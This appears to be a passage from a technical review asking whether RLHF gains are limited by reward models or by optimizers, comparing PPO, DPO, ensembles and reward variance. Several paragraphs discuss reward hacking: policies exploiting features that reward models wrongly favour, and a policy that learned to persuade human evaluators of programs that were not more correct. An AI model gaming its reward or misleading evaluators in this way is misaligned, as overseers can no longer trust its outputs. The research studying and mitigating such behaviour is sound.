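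Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained a less favorable result in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from Llama 2, and evaluated it on 11 benchmarks. They trained reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback (a synthetic set of comparisons) or a mixture of six data sets. They tested each reward model by best-of-16 sampling and by PPO.

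| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 26.1 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 25.7 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 31.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The better reward models chose better answers from a fixed set of candidates, almost doubling the gain from best-of-16. But after PPO, the averages differed by only 1.2 points, and most of the one clear improvement came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers concluded that improvements in reward models are hard to pass on to the policy.

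An optimizer limit would produce that pattern, since the reward models had information that PPO did not use. But PPO also moves the policy toward answers that never appear among the best-of-16 samples, and the better reward models may not have scored those any more accurately. The two columns also cover different tasks. The best-of-16 gains come only from benchmarks with long answers, while the PPO average includes multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, where preference training hardly changed scores regardless of the data used.

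On AlpacaEval 2, the only open-ended benchmark in the table, the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture beat the other three by about 5 points. This is a single result judged by a language model, but it agrees with the findings from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Together, the two papers suggest that better reward models help more on chat benchmarks than a broad average shows.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, examined how closely a policy follows changes in its reward model. They retrained a reward model so that it gave more or less credit for headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before any reinforcement learning, they predicted how much the policy would change its use of each feature $f$:

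$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f] \;\approx\; \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\ r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The covariance is over the current policy's answers to the same prompt $x$, and $\kappa$ is a fitted constant that reflects the speed and length of training. If answers with more headers gain more from the new scores, the policy will write more headers. The forecast explained 82 percent of the change after 200 training steps and 66 percent of the change after real upgrades of the reward model. It also correctly predicted the direction of all 20 clear-cut changes.

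The optimizer also fell short in the same experiments. The policies moved only about half as far as the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies, as if training included an additional hidden penalty. Moving further might not have helped, though. Before the changes, the policies' proxy scores were already about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the scores from stronger judge models, and moving closer to the optimum could simply have widened that gap.

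### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also keep the same data and optimizer but combine several reward models. Coste and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and either penalized answers on which they disagreed or used each answer's lowest score. Suppose three reward models score one answer 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1 and another answer 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The first answer has the higher average, but the lowest-score rule favors the second because its lowest score is 1.0, compared with 0.1 for the first.

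*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this line of work. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimization in tests with a gold reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploited misleading features when every member of the ensemble rewarded them. If all the reward models in an ensemble overvalue bullet points, for example, no rule for combining their scores can detect the mistake.

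In the normal-noise model, suppose that quality and reward model error both have a variance of 1, so that half of any proxy gain is real, and that half of the error variance is common to all reward models in the ensemble. Averaging five reward models reduces the error variance to $0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6$, which raises the real share of the gain to 62.5 percent. Infinitely many reward models would raise it only to 66.7 percent, because averaging cannot remove the shared error, which probably comes from common training data and a common starting model.

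Ensembles also need extra memory and computing because developers must train and run several large models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) instead try to capture uncertainty with a single reward model. Its score is a sum of non-negative factors, and training pushes most of them toward zero to reduce the influence of incidental features such as length. The researchers report substantially less overoptimization than with strong alternatives.

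Disagreement within an ensemble can help find mistakes as well as avoid them. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train one policy to write answers that cause little disagreement and another to write rival answers that cause as much as possible, producing pairs that are candidates for new human labels. They caution that disagreement is only a rough guide, because the members may agree on a wrong preference or disagree while their average is right.

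### Different optimizers with the same preferences

Ivison and colleagues also compared PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the same labeled data from five sources for both. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. In instruction following, the category closest to ordinary chat, the average difference was 0.1 points.

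That small average combines opposite effects. PPO tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval and led by 3.4 points on the second. The only other benchmark in the category is IFEval, which uses programs to check requirements such as word counts, so PPO must have done at least 3 points worse there. PPO's advantage was larger in later runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where it scored 56.0 points for instruction following and DPO scored 50.4. The choice of data mattered more consistently. With DPO held fixed, instruction following ranged from 43.4 to 52.8 points across 14 data sets.

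Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a larger advantage for PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's comparisons of chat answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, and judged the rest ties. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new answers from the policy and labeled them with a reward model came closer, but GPT-4 still preferred PPO's answers, 36 percent to 28 percent.

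The gap was much larger on SafeRLHF, a data set of answers compared for helpfulness and safety. PPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6 to 99.5 percent, while DPO reached only 55.4 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to a mismatch between its starting policy and the answers in the data. When they first fine-tuned the starting policy on safe answers from the data set, DPO reached 71.8 percent. The repeated version of DPO eventually matched PPO on safety but remained less helpful.

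They also prove that every policy PPO can find, given the best possible fit, minimizes DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimizes it. DPO's loss need not rise when probability moves to an answer that nobody compared, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example with three answers. PPO with a KL penalty cannot move probability to an answer that the reference policy never gives.

So an optimizer can lose gains that the preference data would support. But much of DPO's shortfall comes from having no reward signal for new answers, and the repeated version of DPO recovered some of the loss by using a reward model. Comparing DPO with PPO therefore changes both the optimizer and how the preference data is used.

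A cleaner test keeps one frozen reward model and changes only the policy update. Ono and colleagues did this with a method called SignCert-PO. The method estimates how small a change in the reward model's last layer would move an answer's score to the other side of the average for its prompt, and so reverse the direction of the update:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \text{weight}_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

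Here $A_j$ is the difference between the answer's score and the average score, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar h$ is the average representation for the prompt. If two answers both score 0.2 above average, but one is at a distance of 1 from the average representation and the other at a distance of 4, their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.2 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first keeps 75 percent of its weight in the update and the second keeps none.

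In tests on summaries and general instructions, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate in most settings than a standard optimizer, an ensemble and two other safeguards, with a gold reward model as the judge. A better optimizer can therefore improve results without a change to the reward model. SignCert-PO does this by working around the reward model's unreliable scores, which would be unnecessary if the scores were right.

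### When an accurate reward slows training down

A theoretical result also supports the case for an optimizer limit. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can slow reinforcement learning almost without limit. This happens when *reward variance* is low, meaning the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, but policy-gradient methods also depend on how far apart they are.

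Suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad answer with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.1 and 0. Both are 100 percent accurate because they rank the pair correctly. The push toward the good answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, which is 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.025 with the second. Without a KL penalty, training with the second model takes ten times as long to reach the same policy.

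For language models in general, the proof shows that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the average reward variance under the initial policy. In the example, the variance falls by a factor of 100, which raises this bound by a factor of about 4.6. The bound holds for improvement in both the true reward and the proxy.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, using a strong reward model to supply the gold rewards. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models, and made a sixth from the gold rewards by keeping the ranking but shrinking the distances between scores. They put all the reward models on a common scale before training.

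The sixth model was 100 percent accurate, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11. The proxies ranked the policy's own answers correctly 59 to 66 percent of the time and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Gold reward rose much more slowly in training with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

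This result concerns speed. With long enough training, gold reward leveled off sooner with the proxies, and in some cases fell. Accurate reward models also reached any given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. A team with a small training budget could therefore do better with a rough reward model that spreads its scores widely, while a team that trains for longer would need an accurate one. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because selection depends only on how the model ranks the samples.

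The reward model is also partly responsible for low variance. The proxy trained only on the policy's own answers had twice the variance of the one trained only on other models' answers. New comparisons on the current policy's answers may therefore speed up training as well as correct mistakes. The best reward model can also depend on the policy. When the researchers trained several language models against four public reward models, no single reward model gave the highest gold reward for every language model.

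### The same optimizer on checkable tasks

If the same optimizer keeps improving policies on checkable tasks but stalls on chat, the reward is the most likely cause. Xu and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison, improving PPO in three steps and measuring the effect on two kinds of task. On chat, the reward came from a learned model. On the APPS programming problems, a program earned 10 points for passing every test and nothing otherwise.

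| PPO version | Chat, score from a separate reward model | Introductory problems solved | Interview problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
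| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Advantages are the signals that raise or lower each answer's probability, and normalizing them means rescaling them to a standard size. In the programming figures, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts passes.

On chat, basic PPO already achieved 94 percent of the total gain. On programming, the same version made the policy much worse than before training, and the three changes more than doubled the share of competition problems solved. Improving the optimizer clearly mattered where the reward was exact, but it changed the result very little where a learned reward model did the scoring.

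The chat scores have no natural unit, but GPT-4's judgments give a rough idea of their size. A 0.107 difference between PPO and DPO corresponded to a 12-percentage-point lead in GPT-4's choices, and a 0.040 difference between PPO and the repeated version of DPO corresponded to an 8-point lead. By that measure, the 0.012 gain from better tuning would correspond to about 1 to 2 points.

The two tasks also used different starting models, with 7 billion parameters for chat and 34 billion for programming, so the table does not isolate the effect of the reward. A policy trained on an all-or-nothing reward may need more careful tuning than one that receives a graded score for every answer.

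Later training on exact rewards produced much larger gains. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained a pretrained language model directly with GRPO, a relative of PPO, using rules to check the final answers. Over thousands of training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent. DeepSeek says it used no neural reward model at this stage because it had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

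DeepSeek later used preference reward models to make the final R1 model more helpful and harmless. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, however, it relied on supervised examples from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. The company hopes that more robust reward models will remove this restriction. It directly attributes the short training to the reward, but this is an engineering judgment, not the result of a controlled experiment.

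### Other explanations for the contrast

Tasks with checkable answers may have had more headroom than chat. A score of 15.6 percent on a mathematics test can rise a long way, while a supervised chat model already gives acceptable answers to many everyday requests. People also disagree about which chat answer is better, so even a much better model will not win every comparison. But better reward models raised Llama's benchmark average from 31.6 to 40.9 in the Skywork experiment, which suggests that chat had room to improve. Model judges produced those scores, so they weaken the headroom explanation without ruling it out.

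Differences in computing could also explain the contrast, because developers trained on exact rewards for much longer. But developers decide how long to train partly based on the results. Human approval fell when Stiennon and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues kept optimizing against a fixed reward model. When Ivison and colleagues trained for longer, AlpacaEval scores continued to rise while scores on GSM8K and IFEval fell. More computing alone would not have produced a general improvement in these experiments. It is still unclear whether a much better reward model could make thousands of training steps worthwhile on chat.

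Exploration could favor either open-ended tasks or tasks with checkable answers. A policy learns nothing from a reward for correct answers if it never produces one. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0 percent of introductory problems before PPO and 29.4 percent afterwards, despite an exact reward. The share rose from 33.7 to 36.4 percent with 13 billion parameters and from 38.6 to 44.4 percent with 34 billion. Exploration is less of a problem in chat, because the reward model scores every sampled answer and so gives the policy a usable signal from the start.

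The small model's result also makes it harder to interpret the experiment in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter policy for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests. The policy learned to persuade human evaluators without becoming more correct. The incomplete reward is the natural explanation for the persuasion, but it may not explain the lack of progress, since a model of the same size made no progress in Xu and colleagues' experiment with the full tests.

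Mathematics and programming may still have an advantage over chat, because a model can discover that working in steps leads to more correct answers and then apply that habit to every later problem. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely than DPO-trained ones to reason step by step on math problems, even without examples. No single habit is known to improve jokes, condolences and summaries in the same way. So even a perfect reward for open-ended answers might produce slower gains than a perfect reward for mathematics.

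The hardest difference to remove between open-ended and checkable tasks is how they are measured. A pass rate on a fixed set of problems means the same thing at the beginning and end of training, but chat quality has no such scale. Researchers instead use win rates that depend on the opponent, scores from other reward models, or votes from judges who may like long answers. Such judges could miss a real gain, and a large measured gain could consist mostly of style. The claim that open-ended tasks improved less than checkable ones therefore compares quantities in different units.

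These alternatives weaken the argument from checkable tasks, but they do not explain why quality on open-ended tasks falls with continued training. A lack of headroom, computing or exploration would stop progress, but only an imperfect reward would lead the optimizer to make answers worse while their scores continue to rise.

### What practitioners concluded

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, blamed the reward in a widely read post of August 2024, calling RLHF "just barely RL." He compared it to training a Go program on people's impressions of board positions instead of on who won the game. Those impressions could mislead the program, and a strong optimizer would find positions that the reward model wrongly scored highly. He argued that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated full reinforcement learning for language models in an open domain, because nobody knew how to reward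 a good summary or a good joke objectively. He still considered RLHF useful, partly because people find it easier to choose the best of several poems than to write one.

Xu and colleagues attribute more of the shortfall to the optimizer. They argue that PPO had looked weak in academic benchmarks because of how researchers implemented it, and their tuned version beat DPO in every comparison they ran. Their evidence is strongest on programming, where the reward was nearly perfect, and they acknowledge that they did not study how to train a robust reward model.

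Ivison and colleagues rank preference data first, the choice of algorithm second, the reward model third and the training prompts last. This ranking is compatible with the view that the reward model is the main limit, because preference data affect PPO only through the reward model, and in DPO the policy itself plays that role. The top two factors are therefore the quality of the learned preferences and the method that uses them. The ranking averages over mathematics, coding and factual questions, so it does not apply directly to chat.

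A team that agrees with Karpathy would pay for better labels, collect them on the current policy's answers, or look for parts of open-ended tasks that a program can check. A team that agrees with Xu and colleagues would first try larger batches and normalized advantages, which need no new labels. Razin and colleagues' result also suggests a quick check before a long run, measuring how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers.

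A team can also test directly whether the reward model or the optimizer is limiting gains by collecting a few hundred human comparisons. It uses one reward model to select answers from the starting policy by best-of-n sampling, then compares them with answers from a policy trained against the same reward model. If people prefer the selected answers, reinforcement learning has not used all the useful information in the reward model, and the optimizer is worth improving. If they prefer the trained policy's answers but like them less as training continues, the team needs a better reward model. In earlier human comparisons of this kind, people preferred PPO in *AlpacaFarm* and best-of-n sampling for WebGPT.
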